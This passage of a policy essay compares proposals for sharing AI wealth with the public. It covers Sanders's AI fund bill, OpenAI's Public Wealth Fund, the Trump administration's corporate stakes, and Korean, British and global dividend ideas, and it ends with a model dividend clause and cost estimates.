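The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. That would be a good time to rewrite section 9512(d).

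### Objections to the fund itself

Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) objects that the number of "AI companies" is massive. The plan's definition covers chipmakers and the owners of large data centres, and companies with non-AI businesses would have 90 days to split them off. A narrower definition would be easier to administer, but it would leave the fund with fewer kinds of company and could exclude the owners of the chips, who will probably receive some of the income from AI.

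Conservative and libertarian critics worry more about the government as an owner. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* argues that holding company shares directly departs from the practice of stable sovereign wealth funds. Norway's fund keeps most of its money in shares, so this is wrong as stated. But Norway owns small stakes in thousands of companies abroad, while this fund would own half of each company in one industry at home, and payments based on it would be much less stable. Reason (2026) notes that Norway also limits spending to 3% of the fund a year. At 3%, the Sanders payment would be $618.

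Former White House AI chief David Sacks warns that public ownership would merge state and corporate power and could lead to mass surveillance, according to 华尔街见闻's *美国版“AI全民红利”？* (2026). In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suspects that AI companies like the idea because a government that owns their shares might shield them from regulation and competition. The bill's ban on bailouts addresses only part of these concerns. A payment that rises with AI share prices would also give every voter a reason to oppose rules that hurt those companies. This is an argument for funding the dividend from the whole economy.

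### OpenAI's fund and the Trump administration's stakes

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and its Public Wealth Fund would fail most of the checklist because the paper gives no amount, index, funding formula or legal form. The fund is meant to give people without investments a share in AI's growth too. In the passage that Gardels quotes, the fund's returns "could be distributed directly to citizens", and policymakers and AI companies would work out together how to finance it. The fund would invest in companies that use AI as well as those that build it, which would spread the risk better than Sanders's fund.

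OpenAI has since paid others to fill some of the gaps. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced 14 grants in August, including one to compare social wealth funds with other kinds of shared ownership. The results are due in 2027.

OpenAI offered the government a 5% stake, according to Tom's Hardware, which also reports that the plan would include Google, Meta and Anthropic but that they had not said they would join. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as "very preliminary" in July. At the $850 billion valuation given in Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026), a 5% stake would be worth $42.5 billion, and paying out 5% of that each year would give every American about $6. Even if every company in Sanders's estimate gave up 5%, each person would get only about $103 a year.

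The government could acquire donated shares without an appropriation, although Fortune (2026) reports that the administration would probably need Congress's permission to hold them. Cash payments from the Treasury would still need an appropriation. Axios mentions another option, putting shares into Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Families would then own the shares, so it would be harder for a later Congress to take them back, and nobody would have to vote on a payment each year. But most adults couldn't have an account unless Congress expanded eligibility, and owners could eventually sell their shares.

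President Trump said in June that "pieces could be given to the American public", but his administration has so far bought stakes without creating a dividend. On 1 December, CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reported that the government holds shares in 41 companies and that Trump had raised the idea of investing in Nvidia. Schena says income from these holdings goes back to the government with no specified use. Ehsan (2026) notes in *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* that no agency publishes an official list of the holdings. Without a list, nobody could check a dividend that depended on them.

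### South Korea, Britain and a global dividend

In a social media post in May 2026, Kim Yong-beom, the South Korean president's policy chief, suggested a "citizen dividend" from AI's excess profits, 华尔街见闻 reported. The value of the chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix had soared, and he argued that the public should share in those gains. The proposal's weak point is its funding. Samsung's chip division lost almost 15 trillion won in 2023, so a dividend tied to its excess profits would have paid nothing that year. The newer proposal from the ruling party's chairman would use extra tax revenue from the chip boom, which is easier to measure but rises and falls with the same industry. Either version would need a large reserve and a definition of "excess" or "extra" that a finance ministry couldn't revise each year.

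The Labour MP Liam Byrne, citing growing opposition to data centres in the United States, has proposed that Britain create a National AI Dividend Fund to help build AI infrastructure and share the wealth from it (Byrne (2026), in *A Piece of the Machine*). Public investment would give people a claim on the income without forcing companies to hand over shares. But a fund that builds data centres spends money years before it earns any, and it has to keep replacing chips that wear out or go out of date. A law based on Byrne's idea should therefore specify how to subtract those costs and what other source will fund the early dividends.

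The Windfall Trust, a research organisation, has the broadest aim. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova proposes regular payments to people in every country, starting with the poorest communities and raising the minimum over time. She argues that AI is built on the knowledge of all humanity, and that the countries most exposed to job losses often have the least tax revenue to respond. She considers several funding sources, including shares in AI companies, fees from firms that replace large parts of their workforce, and national taxes. She thinks an earlier idea, a voluntary promise by AI companies to share very large profits, is too weak because companies can shift or hide profits.

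Yelizarova acknowledges that the legal basis is unsolved. The essay has no amount, index or enforcement mechanism. For scale, paying a dollar a day to each of the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty would cost about $290 billion a year, nearly as much as the Sanders payout. Governments would have to keep sending that money to people who can't vote for them, so this proposal needs independent funding more than any of the others.

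She contrasts Alaska's dividend with that of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, which shares casino revenue among its members under tribal law and holds children's shares in trust until they are adults. She also describes how Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the 1990s. Many people who needed cash sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few rich buyers ended up with ownership. This supports Growiec and colleagues' warning against letting people sell their shares. Trammell and Ho would also limit borrowing against future payments, as American law does for Social Security.

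### A model clause

This version puts an output link and a price floor into a law that an ordinary reader could follow.

1. Everyone who has lived in the country for a year receives the same payment every month, whatever their age or nationality.
2. The yearly amount is 1% of average output per head over the last five years, in current prices. It is never less than last year's amount raised with the consumer price index. If prices fall, the amount stays the same until the index passes its earlier peak.
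3. This law releases the money every year without another vote. If the dividend's own revenue and reserve fall short, the general budget pays the rest.
4. If the government pays less than the formula gives, it owes each person the difference, with inflation added, and next year's calculation starts from the full amount. The legislature may postpone an increase for one year if it publishes its reasons.
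5. No benefit programme may count the payment as income or savings. Nobody may sell, pledge or seize it, except to pay child support.
6. Any recipient or public defender may sue on behalf of everyone, and a court may order the government to pay.
7. By 1 October each year, the statistical office publishes the next amount, its buying power, its share of average income, and what people in different circumstances keep. If the office misses the date, the payment rises by last year's percentage until the office corrects it.
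8. The legislature reviews the 1% every five years and may raise it by an ordinary vote. The constitution requires the payment to keep its buying power over any three-year period.

In the United States, this would pay about $900 a person and cost a little over $300 billion a year. The payment is by far the largest expense, but clause 3 could also be expensive. If Sanders's fund existed and its companies paid 1%, the fund would supply $70 billion, and taxpayers would have to provide more than $230 billion. The price floor costs nothing in most years, but in a slump like the earlier example it would add around $55 billion a year. Exempting the payment from SSI's rules would add about 2% to the total, and exempting it from the rules for food and housing aid would add somewhat more. Publishing the figures and allowing lawsuits would cost very little.

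The constitutional guarantee in clause 8 would be the hardest part to enact. An American amendment needs two thirds of both chambers of Congress and three quarters of the states, and the last one took effect in 1992. A drafter could settle for a Senate rule requiring 60 votes to cut the dividend but only a simple majority to increase it.

Clause 3 is the next hardest, since legislators would give up their yearly control over a large sum. It still deserves priority over the index if a drafter has to choose, because even an indexed dividend pays nothing in a year when the legislature releases no money. The exemptions in clause 5 would cost little, but Congress would have to change the rules of several programmes, preferably before the first payment.
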